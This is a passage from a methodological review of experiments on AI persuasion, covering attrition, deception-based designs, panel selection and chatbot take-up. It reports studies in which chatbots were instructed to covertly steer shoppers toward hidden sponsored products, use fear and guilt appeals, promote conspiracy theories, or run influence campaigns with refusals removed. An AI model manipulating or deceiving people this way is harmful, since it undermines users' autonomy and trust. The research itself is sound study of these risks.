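But the equation does not include the arm, so b₁ compares people who changed a lot with people who changed a little, and how much they changed was not randomly assigned. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but argue that confounding is unlikely because another influence would have to arise during the roughly eight minutes between the first two ratings and still matter a month later.

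Random error in the ratings can produce the same pattern without any such influence. Suppose nobody's opinion changes, and each rating is a fixed opinion plus an independent error. The second rating still helps predict the later one because both measure the same opinion. If every pair of ratings has correlation r, b₁ equals r / (1 + r), which is 0.47 when r is 0.9. The analysis would then imply that 47% of the change had lasted, even though no opinion had changed. The simulations could not reveal this problem because their first two ratings contained no measurement error.

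The conversations did change opinions, so the 0.34 may combine lasting persuasion with this artefact. In the Kirk follow-up, b₁ for other popular conspiracy theories was 0.19 in the debunking arm and 0.20 in the control arms, where beliefs had barely moved on average. Costello and colleagues expected changes to persist to some extent whatever their cause, and they call the evidence merely suggestive. Measurement error could also explain why the values were similar.

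Both teams also multiplied the AI's immediate effect by an estimate of how strongly immediate beliefs predict later ones. Only the immediate effect comes from random assignment, so the product has the same weakness as b₁.

Comparing the arms at follow-up is less precise but closer to what people usually mean by a lasting effect. In the US election experiment, the estimated difference in candidate preference at follow-up was 26% of the original effect and was not significant. Participants who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris (p = 0.022), but the two arms hardly differed in their intention to vote for Trump. Selective return could bias these comparisons too.

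## Selection in studies of manipulation and deception

Researchers who study covert influence cannot tell participants in advance what they are testing, because people who expect a chatbot to mislead them will talk to it differently. So the researchers describe the study only partly, deceive the participants and explain afterwards. As a result, they lose some participants whom an openly described study would have kept.

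### A shopping experiment with hidden sponsors

Selection starts at recruitment. Prolific lets researchers limit a study to people who have agreed to take part in research involving deception. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this for the two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, which tested whether a chatbot can steer shoppers. They also excluded 3,726 people who did not regularly read ebooks, about 65% of those who answered the screening survey. Both filters came before assignment, so they don't bias the comparison between arms, but people who have agreed to be deceived may be more relaxed about deception than other people, or more alert to it.

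Each of the 2,012 participants chose an ebook from a catalogue of 5,495. The software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books it showed them as sponsored. Participants in one arm used an ordinary search page, and those in the other arms talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. They made that decision again after the researchers told them about the sponsorship.

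| Arm | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | −5.0 points |
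| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | −5.2 points |

Salvi and colleagues excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, and Prolific then offered the place to somebody else. They do not report in the main text how many people each arm lost this way, or how many quit. The final arms have between 400 and 404 people, but replacement would have made the arms about equal in size however uneven the losses were. Replacement also does not make the arms comparable again. If stubborn people quit because of the persuasive chatbot, their replacements get the same chatbot, and the stubborn ones among them may quit too.

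The main result could hold even with heavy attrition. The persuasive chatbot beat the search page by 38.8 percentage points, so worst-case bounds would exclude zero unless each arm had lost about 28% or more of its participants. The evidence that labels barely help is weaker. The 5.7-point drop was not significant, and the comparison was not randomized because the researchers ran the unlabelled arm in January and the labelled one in February.

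### Suspicion, withdrawal and people whom ethics rules keep out

Researchers who deceive participants sometimes exclude anyone who saw through the deception, reasoning that the treatment failed for those people. Salvi and colleagues kept them and treated suspicion as an outcome. Excluding them would have removed 90 of the 404 people who used the persuasive chatbot but only 47 of the 402 who used the search page. The share of the remaining 314 chatbot users who chose a sponsored book could then have been anywhere from 50% to 79%, depending on what the excluded 90 had chosen.

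If the people who notice a sales pitch are mostly the ones who resist it, excluding them makes the chatbot look more persuasive than it is. This exclusion would bias the results most in the labelled arm, where it would remove two in five participants. The label is meant to make people suspicious, so the analysis would lose many of the people for whom the label worked.

Ethics rules often also allow participants to withdraw their data after the debriefing. By then they know what the study was about and how they responded, so the decision can depend directly on the outcome. Someone who feels foolish about being taken in has a reason to withdraw that someone who resisted does not. In the earlier example of 500 open and 500 resistant people per arm, if 60 open people withdraw from the AI arm and nobody else does, the estimated effect falls from 8 points to 6.9.

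Analysts also have fewer ways to correct for withdrawal than for ordinary dropout. A person who quits halfway leaves a first rating, which the analyst can carry forward or use for weighting, but a person who withdraws may want all their data deleted. Researchers who keep only a count of withdrawals in each arm can still calculate worst-case bounds, so that count is worth publishing.

The last column of the table suggests that withdrawal rates could differ between arms. After learning about the sponsorship, a net 5% or so of the people in each persuasion arm gave up a book they had wanted to keep, compared with about 1% in the search arm. Giving up a book is not the same as withdrawing data, but both are reactions to the news.

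Ethics rules also limit who takes part and what the AI may do to them. Akbulut and colleagues regard causing real harm to participants as indefensible, and they leave techniques that exploit vulnerable people to future research. Leaving such people out may hardly change the average effect, but the study would then miss the people most at risk. If 2% of a population would move by 40 points and everyone else by 8, the average is 8.6 points with the vulnerable group and 8 without it.

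### When the model refuses to mislead

In a study of deception, the treatment can fail because the AI won't deliver it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had this problem in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it.

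An AI classifier first checked that each participant's description was genuinely ambivalent, and the researchers admitted only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75 on a 0 to 100 scale. Otherwise, if one AI had tried to convert sceptics and the other to dissuade believers, the comparison would have confounded the direction of the argument with the kind of person hearing it. The results therefore do not describe committed believers or people who reject the theory.

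The table shows the average change in belief. Each of the first three rows is a separate experiment, and the last four rows are the models in the fourth experiment. The last column gives the share of conversations in which the AI tried to promote the theory when told to.

| Model | Told to promote | Told to debunk | Tried to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 97% |
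| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 97% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 21% |

When it was supposed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in 15.6%. People assigned to hear a case for the theory therefore came to believe it less.

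The formula for the complier average causal effect does not work here. Dividing −14.0 by the 21.4% of conversations in which GPT-5.2 complied gives −65 points, which is hardly possible for people who all started between 25 and 75. The formula assumes that an undelivered treatment has no effect, but in most of these conversations the participant received the opposite treatment.

Excluding conversations in which the AI did not follow its instructions reintroduces the problem of post-treatment exclusion. Compliance may depend on the theory, because a theory with little evidence is harder to promote with accurate claims. In the third experiment, the AI complied 99.5% of the time when debunking and 85.2% when promoting. Almost all the participants excluded for noncompliance would therefore come from the promoting arm, and they could well be the ones whose theories had the least evidence.

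Costello and colleagues dealt with this by labelling whether the AI complied with its instruction in each conversation and whether it would have complied with the opposite instruction. They could judge compliance early because the participant's own description opened the chat and the label depended on the AI's first substantive reply. They kept the 740 of 818 conversations in which the AI would have complied either way. These resemble always-responders, except that the model's behaviour defines the group.

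With everyone included, debunking moved belief 6.4 points further than promotion. Among the 740, the advantage was 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 6.1. So roughly half the gap came from the AI's failure to follow instructions, and the rest probably came from the weaker case it could make with accurate claims. This second contribution is uncertain, because the interval barely excludes zero and the researchers had not planned the analysis.

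The choice of group mattered even more in the fourth experiment, where participants also wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking shifted these posts about three times as much as promotion did in compliant conversations, and 28 times as much across all conversations. The larger ratio is relevant to what would happen if people gave these instructions to the four models as released. If an attacker has removed a model's refusals, the smaller ratio is more relevant, as is the first experiment, where the researchers had removed them.

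Costello and colleagues call their full analysis "intention-to-treat", but they define it as everyone randomised who finished the study. It therefore includes participants whose AI disobeyed its instructions but excludes those who quit. They state that attrition did not differ between the arms in any experiment, but their main text gives no counts. Even if the rates were similar, different kinds of people could have quit each arm, since participants found the debunking AI more adversarial than the one that argued for the conspiracy theory.

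The experiments also had no arm without a persuasive conversation, because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who discussed something neutral. Random assignment therefore protects the estimate of the total difference between the two arms, 25.7 points in the first experiment, but not the separate estimates of the rise and the fall. If ratings would have drifted up by 1 point anyway, the true effects would be +12.6 and −13.1 instead of +13.6 and −12.1. Even a drift that small would matter for the claim that AI promotes conspiracy theories about as well as it debunks them, because that claim compares the sizes of the rise and the fall.

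Participants were not randomly assigned to the different experiments, so comparisons between experiments could also reflect differences in who took part. Participants averaged 59 years old in the second experiment and 48 in the third, where the instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promotion from 11.9 points to 4.6. Age probably does not explain that drop, because it had no reliable link with how much people changed their views, and the effect of debunking was similar in both samples.

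Attrition in these studies also raises an ethical problem, because participants who quit before the AI's false claims are corrected leave still believing them. After the promotional chat, participants learned that the AI might have lied, then talked to a second AI that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro

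Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments for Google DeepMind, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. They recruited 10,101 participants through crowd-working platforms. About a third turned over information cards that favoured one option. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to steer them. For half of these people, the model was instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, it had the same goal but was instructed not to deceive them or invent misinformation.

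The researchers deceived participants about more than the model's hidden goal. In the finance experiments, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform and divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments they chose between two food supplements, and in the policy experiments they gave an opinion on a national issue. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the civic groups that supposedly helped run the policy study.

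Participants then decided whether to sign a petition or consult an adviser, and whether to commit some of their bonus money to their choice by donating it, investing it or spending it on a trial of the supplement. The session ended with a video and a written explanation of the deception, then a compulsory quiz.

Participants who began neutral or on the AI's side counted as strengthened in their belief if they moved at least halfway from their first rating to the end of the scale. Those who began on the other side counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint. The table compares the odds of each outcome with the odds among people who read the cards. The first number in each cell is for the model told to manipulate, and the second for the model given only the goal.

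| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Petition or adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The AI had by far its largest effects in finance. In health, the model given only the goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users, so part of the difference between topics may come from the control arm.

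Akbulut and colleagues report how many people they analysed in each arm, but not how many they assigned, how many quit, whom they excluded or how many withdrew after the debriefing. The design could have made dropout uneven between arms in several ways. Participants in the AI arms had to complete five exchanges with a chatbot, while those in the policy control arm had to open six cards. The policy experiments also barred people from leaving the browser window, to stop them looking up the invented civic groups.

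In finance, the two AI arms contain 1,144 and 1,145 people, while the card arm contains 1,020. The arms in the other two subjects are close to equal. If each person had an equal chance of entering each arm, differences as large as those in finance would arise only about one time in a hundred. The researchers may have assigned fewer people to the card arm, or that arm may have lost more people, which would be the reverse of the usual pattern. A reader cannot tell which happened without knowing how many people were assigned to each arm.

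Readers can still calculate how much attrition each result could withstand. The next table uses results from the model told to manipulate. Its last column shows the share of participants each arm would have to lose before worst-case bounds included an effect of zero, ignoring sampling error.

| Outcome | AI | Cards | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, strengthened belief | 49.1% | 16.8% | 24% |
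| Finance, invested bonus | 62.3% | 52.1% | 9% |
| Health, flipped belief | 55.1% | 46.3% | 8% |
| Policy, signed petition | 40.3% | 33.6% | 6% |
| Policy, donated bonus | 14.7% | 12.1% | 2.5% |

Other experiments with persuasive chatbots have lost from under 1% to nearly 12% of the participants in an arm. Losses in that range could not explain the change in financial beliefs, but they could explain the petition result. Google DeepMind has not published the figures needed to determine whether they do.

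The differences between countries are hard to interpret. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 tests, while UK and US participants differed significantly in five of the 12 listed comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not apply in another.

But these tests combine all three arms, including the people who only read cards. They show that people in India gave different answers, but not that the AI affected them differently. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the health and policy experiments, although fewer strengthened their beliefs. They may have been more willing to commit money regardless of what they had read. A test of whether the AI's influence differed by country would calculate the gap between the AI and the cards within each country and then compare the gaps.

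Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of nationality, because the policies and funds differed between India and the other two countries, and crowd workers in India may be less typical of their country than crowd workers in the UK are of theirs. If dropout also differed by country, it would further confound the comparison.

### What developers disclose

In an earlier developer study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic asked 3,832 people to rate a claim, read an argument of about 250 words for it and rate the claim again. Three people judged each argument. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, were about as persuasive as those by human writers. Anthropic's account gives no figures for dropout or exclusions, but the company released its data, so outsiders can examine more than the account reports.

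Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that repeat workers were much more common among readers of human arguments than among readers of AI arguments. This imbalance would make the human writers look less persuasive than they were if people who have already rated several arguments tend to change their opinions less on the next one, but more persuasive if repeat workers have learned that researchers like to see opinions change. They also objected that Anthropic had compared human and AI arguments across different claims instead of within the same claim.

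The same paper criticises OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model, which rated political persuasion as a medium risk. OpenAI had relied mainly on raters who judged how persuasive a message seemed. Studies that use raters avoid many of the losses described here because they don't have to deceive participants or change their minds. But the messages that people consider persuasive are rarely the ones that change opinions, so ratings can mismeasure persuasiveness even when none are missing.

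Tests on simulated users involve no human participants. In its safety assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the model could run an influence campaign against simulated targets. It used a "helpful-only" variant without the usual training to refuse, which avoids the problem of the model refusing to deliver the treatment. The variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. But the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were not human and partly because the scores seemed to have reached the test's ceiling.

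Dropout figures covering several developers' models are available only from outside researchers such as Chen and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people.

A simulated user cannot drop out or be harmed, so researchers can let the AI behave more aggressively than an ethics committee would allow with people. Akbulut and colleagues ran such simulations alongside their policy experiments, using a language model to play participants with different levels of knowledge and resistance. When told to manipulate, Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users, but in only 30.3% of its replies to people. Without that instruction, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated participants probably behaved differently from people in conversation, so even a test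 of the model's behavior can depend on who it is talking to.

Counting manipulative replies does not measure how many people change their minds. With real participants, the model told to manipulate used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the model given only the goal, but in the policy experiments the two did not differ significantly on any outcome. Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the participant agreeing. In 2024, Anthropic had models score the persuasiveness of arguments, and the scores did not correlate well with the opinion changes its human participants reported.

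## Who joins online panels, and how far their results carry over

Most AI persuasion studies use participants from online panels, who are not a random sample of the public. They volunteered and take studies for money, often on terms that reward careful reading. Someone who reads slowly or hates typing will find the work badly paid and probably give it up. Panel members spend a lot of time online, so they may also use AI more than other people.

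*Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, often complete dozens of academic surveys in a week.

Each study then narrows the sample further. In the large UK experiments of 2025, the consent form mentioned an AI model, so people who dislike chatbots could leave at that point, and the writing test screened out others. The people who remain after such filters are probably more comfortable with typing and with AI than the panel as a whole.

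### When the mix of people matters

An unusual sample can still give the right answer. If an AI would move everyone by 8 points, it will move any group of people by 8 points, however odd the group. The average effect in a population is

population effect = sum of (each group's share of the population × the effect in that group)

so the mix matters only if effects differ between the kinds of people a panel has too many of and the kinds it has too few of.

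Suppose an AI moves frequent AI users by 12 points and everyone else by 4. In a panel where 80% are frequent users, the average effect is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 4, or 10.4 points. If only 40% of the public are frequent users, the public's average is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4, or 7.2 points. The panel's figure is 3.2 points too high for the public. With two groups, the error is the difference between the panel's and the public's share of frequent users (0.4) times the difference between the two groups' effects (8 points).

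The same idea works for any number of groups:

error = r × (spread of the chance of joining) × (spread of the effects)

Here r is the correlation, across the public, between how much the AI would persuade a person and how likely that person is to be in the sample relative to the average. Both spreads are standard deviations. In the example, frequent users are twice as common in the panel as in the public, and other people are a third as common. The spread is 0.82 for relative likelihood of being in the sample and 3.92 points for persuasion, and the correlation is 1, so the error is again 3.2 points. If joining is unrelated to persuadability, r and the error are both zero.

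Researchers can correct the mix by weighting. Each frequent user in the panel counts as 0.4 / 0.8, or half a person, and each of the others as 0.6 / 0.2, or three people. The weighted effect is 7.2 points. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, and 1,000 participants weighted this way give about the same precision as 500 unweighted ones. Quotas avoid this loss of precision by fixing the mix at recruitment, for example by admitting 400 frequent users and 600 others.

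Both methods work only if the researcher has asked participants about AI use and knows how common it is in the public. Quotas and weights usually cover traits such as age, sex, education and party. If the panel already matched the public on these traits, weighting on them would leave the estimate at 10.4.

Weighting on the right trait can also fail if panel members differ from the rest of their group. Suppose half of the public's less frequent AI users would never join a study that mentions a chatbot, and that the AI would move them by only 1 point. The average effect on the public is then 0.4 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 1, or 6.3 points. The weighted estimate is still 7.2 because the sample includes none of the people who would refuse to join.

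### Repeating experiments on national samples

Researchers can test how much this matters in practice by running the same experiment on a convenience sample and a national one. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared 27 such pairs, with a total of 101,745 survey responses. The national samples came mostly from a panel that recruits people through randomly selected addresses and phone numbers and provides internet access to those who lack it. The convenience samples came from Mechanical Turk.

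Earlier work had found similar average effects in the two kinds of sample. That could happen because most people respond alike, or because people respond differently for reasons unrelated to joining a panel. To distinguish between these explanations, Coppock and colleagues estimated effects separately for 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party.

The two samples gave significantly different effects in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%), where chance alone would produce about 20. They never showed significant effects in opposite directions. Within each experiment, most groups' effects were close to the overall average, and the groups that responded most in one sample were usually not those that responded most in the other. Coppock and colleagues concluded that the samples agreed mainly because effects varied little from person to person.

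People in national samples may respond slightly less than people on Mechanical Turk. For each group, the researchers fitted a line predicting the national effect from the Mechanical Turk effect, where a slope of 1 means that the two effects increase by the same amount. Fifteen of the 16 slopes are below 1, and the slopes average about 0.87. This evidence is weak, because only one slope differs significantly from 1 and the groups overlap. If the same pattern held for AI persuasion, the 9.4-point average effect in the large UK experiments would be about 8.2 points in a national sample.

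This result may not hold for conversations with chatbots, because these experiments all predate today's chatbots and the six traits do not include trust in AI or experience with it. People's experiences can also vary more in a conversation than with a fixed survey text, because they choose what to ask and how much to say.

National samples also have a selection problem, since fewer than one in ten people may accept the first invitation. When survey organisations have offered reluctant people more money and visited them at home, they have found similar average effects among those who then joined, but the effects on people who still refuse can't be checked.

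### Four votes in three countries

Lin and colleagues recruited 1,169 people from Prolific and 1,137 from CloudResearch Connect for the US election experiment on AI persuasion. They also ran experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), and on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs (501).

In the election experiments, participants named the policy issue that mattered most to them or, in half of the US conversations, the personal quality they most wanted in a candidate. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of two candidates. In Massachusetts, the possible conditions depended on participants' initial support for the measure, rated from 0 to 100. Those below 20 talked to either an AI that argued for the measure or a control AI. Those above 80 talked to either an AI that argued against it or a control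 AI. Everyone else talked to an AI that argued either for or against it.

| Experiment | Comparison | Effect in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US election | Pro-Trump AI against pro-Harris AI | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian election | Pro-Poilievre AI against pro-Carney AI | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish election | Pro-Nawrocki AI against pro-Trzaskowski AI | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Ballot measure, middle group (193 people) | AI for against AI opposed | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
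| Ballot measure, strong opponents (99) | AI for against control | 14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| Ballot measure, strong supporters (209) | AI opposed against control | −5.6 | −8.9 to −2.3 |

When two AIs argue opposite sides, the gap between the people they talked to combines two shifts in opposite directions. In Canada and Poland, each AI moved people about 5 points from where they started.

The AIs also changed how people said they would vote. Compared with the rival AI, the pro-Harris AI raised the share planning to vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump AI raised Trump's share by 2.2. In Canada, the increases were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre. In the first round in Poland, they were 9.5 points for Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Nawrocki.

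The Canadian and Polish figures in the table are for an AI with standard instructions. Telling the AI to avoid facts and evidence cut the gap to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. In Poland, telling it not to tailor its arguments to the person, or giving it no advice on how to persuade, did not significantly change the gap.

The effect was more than three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the US. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts changed little. Differences between the participants in each country could also contribute, and Akbulut and colleagues warn against applying results from one country to another. Even if a panel mirrors the electorate perfectly, an estimate from one election is a poor guide to the next.

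### How the samples leaned

The samples in these experiments were more liberal than the voters. In the US sample, 55% preferred Harris, but Trump won more votes. In the Polish sample, 56% preferred Trzaskowski, who lost the runoff. In the Massachusetts sample, strong supporters of the psychedelics measure outnumbered strong opponents by two to one, but the state's voters rejected it. The Canadian sample preferred Carney to Poilievre by 61% to 39%, although their parties finished within three points of each other. Supporters of smaller parties may account for some of that gap.

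This lean barely affects the comparison between two opposing AIs. In the US experiment, the gap between the two AIs was 0.77 points larger for each standard deviation closer to Trump a person started. A sample that was on average a fifth of a standard deviation more pro-Trump would therefore have given a gap of about 3.0 points instead of 2.9. Almost everyone starts out opposed to one of the two candidates, so when one AI can hardly move a person, the other still has room to.

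A panel's political lean matters more when estimating the effect of a single campaign's chatbot, because the AIs moved opponents of the candidate they argued for further than supporters. A panel with too few Trump supporters would understate how much a pro-Harris chatbot could shift the whole electorate and overstate how much a pro-Trump one could.

The turnout results show how a panel can make AI look weaker than it is. The researchers told each AI to make supporters of its candidate more likely to vote and supporters of the other candidate less likely. Among Harris supporters who started below 100 on a 0 to 100 scale of voting likelihood, those who talked to the pro-Harris AI ended 5.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. Among those who started at 100, the difference was 0.5 points.

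The overall difference for Harris supporters was 2.1 points, which implies that about two thirds of them had started at 100. If only 40% of her supporters in the electorate were that certain, the reweighted difference would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 5.2, or 3.3 points. Lin and colleagues made this split after seeing the data, so the exact figures are tentative. But people who sign up to answer questions for researchers may well be keener to vote than average, and a ceiling at 100 leaves their scores little room to rise.

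### What the referees asked

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published for the study, an anonymous referee objected that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments, especially if they are already on a survey platform and expect to complete a task. The referee wrote that distraction, cynicism or reluctance might make the AI less persuasive in a real campaign.

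Lin and colleagues accepted the point. They acknowledged in the paper that people who join panels and choose studies involving AI may show larger effects than people who don't, and that getting voters, particularly the other side's supporters, to talk to a campaign's chatbot at all will be a major challenge. When the same referee asked how representative the samples were, they published the distributions of participants' traits and pointed to the new experiments in Canada and Poland. Those experiments show that the effect also occurs outside the United States, but everyone in them had also agreed to take part in a study, so they can't settle whether people who opt in show larger effects.

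The referee had also asked whether some groups were easier to persuade, so the researchers used causal forests, a machine-learning method for finding traits that predict larger or smaller effects. They found no evidence that gender, education or race mattered. Effects were somewhat smaller among older people. Across the experiments, effects were consistently smaller among politically involved people and larger among people who trusted AI, but the AI still had a significant effect on people with high involvement or low trust.

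A panel that is younger and more trusting of AI than the public would overstate the effect, while one that is more politically involved would understate it. However, participants had only moderate trust in AI after the conversation, averaging about 53 out of 100 in the US and 49 in Canada.

Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, asked whether the results came mainly from people who already talked to AI in daily life. Lin and colleagues had asked about regular AI use in the Canadian and Polish surveys. Heavier users seemed to respond more, by 2.4 points in Canada (95% interval −0.3 to 5.0) and 0.8 in Poland (−2.6 to 4.2). The researchers concluded that AI habits were not a key influence.

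The data do not rule out a sizeable effect. A rough pooling of the two estimates gives 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 3.9. This is probably the change per standard deviation of AI use, since the researchers standardised most of their other measures. If so, and if panel members used AI one standard deviation more than the public, a 10-point gap in the panel could be from about 6 to just over 10 points in the public.

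Another referee worried that people who finish a chat may be friendlier to AI than those who leave. Of the people who completed the opening questions, 6.1% did not finish the US study and 9.7% did not finish the Canadian one. In Poland, 11.0% of those who started did not finish. The researchers found no sign that more people dropped out with one AI than with the other. This supports the comparison between the two AIs but does not show that the people who stayed were typical. The software saved only complete conversations, so the researchers could not see when people left. Dropout was high enough that worst-case bounds on the effect include zero in all three elections, but the effect could be zero only if the missing answers were extremely lopsided.

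Consent also depends on what people think they are agreeing to. According to the study that Nature Asia (2025) covered, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They disclosed the instruction to persuade only afterwards. Voters who open a chatbot with a candidate's name on it would have more reason to be on their guard than these participants did. Nature Asia reported instead that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and gave this as a reason to doubt that the effects would carry over to real politics.

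### Practised, careless and automated participants

Experience with studies could bias an estimate in either direction, as with the repeat workers in Anthropic's 2024 study. People who have taken part in hundreds of studies may give the answer they think the researchers want (a demand effect), or they may respond less because they have heard the arguments before.

Carelessness among participants usually shrinks the measured effect, but it seems to have made little difference in the US election experiment, where excluding people who failed an attention check barely changed the result. Participants there wrote about 32 words in their first message and only one or two fewer in each later round. First messages averaged 24 words in Canada and 15 in Poland. These averages don't rule out that some people typed almost nothing.

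Participants can also hand the work to an AI system. Some might paste in a model's replies during the chat and then give their own ratings, so they would have read little of the argument. Others might leave the whole survey to an AI agent. The measured effect is then

(1 − b) × H + b × M

where b is the share of automated participants in each arm, H is the effect on humans, and M is the difference that the persuasive chat makes to the automated ratings. The table gives the measured effect when the AI moves humans by 10 points.

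| Automated share | Automated ratings do not move | Automated ratings move by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 13.0 |

An AI agent that plays a consistent character might repeat its first rating, which would shrink the measured effect. An agent that tends to agree with whoever it is talking to might inflate the effect by reporting a large change in opinion. So even researchers who knew what share of responses were automated could not correct the estimate without also knowing how the agents answered.

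The usual entry tests do little to keep AI agents out of a sample. A current model can follow an instruction hidden in a long question and write a coherent paragraph about what it would change in the world. The tests can even raise the share of AI agents, because some humans fail them. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are AI agents, and all of them pass but only 80% of the humans do, the AI share rises from 10% to about 12%. A low failure rate on an attention check is therefore weak evidence that a sample contains few AI agents.

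Researchers can look for other traces, such as pasted text or impossibly fast typing. The persuasive conversation provides the most evidence because participants write most there, but checking a writing task completed before random assignment avoids excluding people based on what they do after treatment begins.

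## When people can choose whether to talk to a persuasive AI

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers assigned people to a conversation with an AI and paid them for it. A political campaign can't assign voters to a conversation, so it has to find them and get and keep their attention, and most will ignore the campaign.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a two-step process. A person has to *receive* a message, by coming across it and paying it some attention, before they can *accept* it. Chen and colleagues built their 2025 paper around this account because research on AI persuasion had concentrated on acceptance. In a forced-exposure experiment, the researchers make sure that participants receive the message, so the result measures how much the conversation persuades people who have it, but not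 how many people would choose to have it.

Estimating the effect on a whole population requires both quantities:

population effect = share reached × average effect among those reached

The formula assumes that the chatbot affects only the people it reaches. If people repeat its arguments to their friends, the population effect is larger.

The formula uses the average effect on people who would choose to talk to the chatbot, whereas a forced-exposure experiment measures the average effect on everyone assigned to talk to it. Suppose an AI would move the whole population by an average of 8 points if everyone had to talk to it, but only 1% would choose to. If that 1% are typical, the population effect is 0.08 points. If they mostly want to argue with the AI and move by 2 points, the effect is 0.02 points. If they are undecided people looking for advice and move by 20 points, it is 0.2 points.

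In this example, the results vary tenfold depending on who volunteers, but all three are far smaller than the 8 points from the experiment. When take-up is this low, using the experimental result as a forecast for the population is a much bigger mistake than misjudging who would volunteer.

### Advertising a chatbot on social media

To find out how many people would talk to a persuasive chatbot, Chen and colleagues advertised one on Meta's platforms in early 2025. The chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. One advertisement simply invited people to chat, and a later one offered a $1 gift card.

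| | No payment | $1 offered |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that saw the advertisement | 14,523 | 8,253 |
| Clicked (no payment) or took the survey ($1 offered) | 650 | 248 |
| Wrote at least one message | 55 | 102 |
| Wrote at least two messages | – | 73 |
| Spent on advertising and gift cards | $199.74 | $264.35 |

With the payment, 73 of 8,253 people (0.9%) held a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. About 1.2% wrote at least one, compared with 0.4% without it. The advertisements ran a month apart and the researchers didn't randomise who saw which, so the payment may not account for the whole difference.

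The $1 gift card got fewer people to talk to the chatbot than these figures suggest. Of the 248 people who took the survey, 59% typed nothing to the chatbot, so they saw only its greeting, which contained no argument. Since 168 people gave an email address to receive the gift card, at least 66 of them claimed it without typing anything to the chatbot.

Participants from Prolific behaved very differently from the Meta users. In the first of the 2025 survey experiments, the participant in the median conversation wrote about 98 words over four messages. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts from the two sources and found the Prolific participants more persuadable or more willing to engage. However, transcripts are better evidence of engagement than of changes of opinion, and the researchers did not report an effect on opinion among the Meta users.

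A campaign might do even worse than these advertisements did, because a university ran them and people tend to respond more readily to university surveys than to those from other organisations.

### The price of a vote

Chen and colleagues used these results to compare the cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot and with a YouTube video ad. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the effect on that person. They counted a "vote" as one more person supporting the tuition policy about a month later, not as a changed vote in an election.

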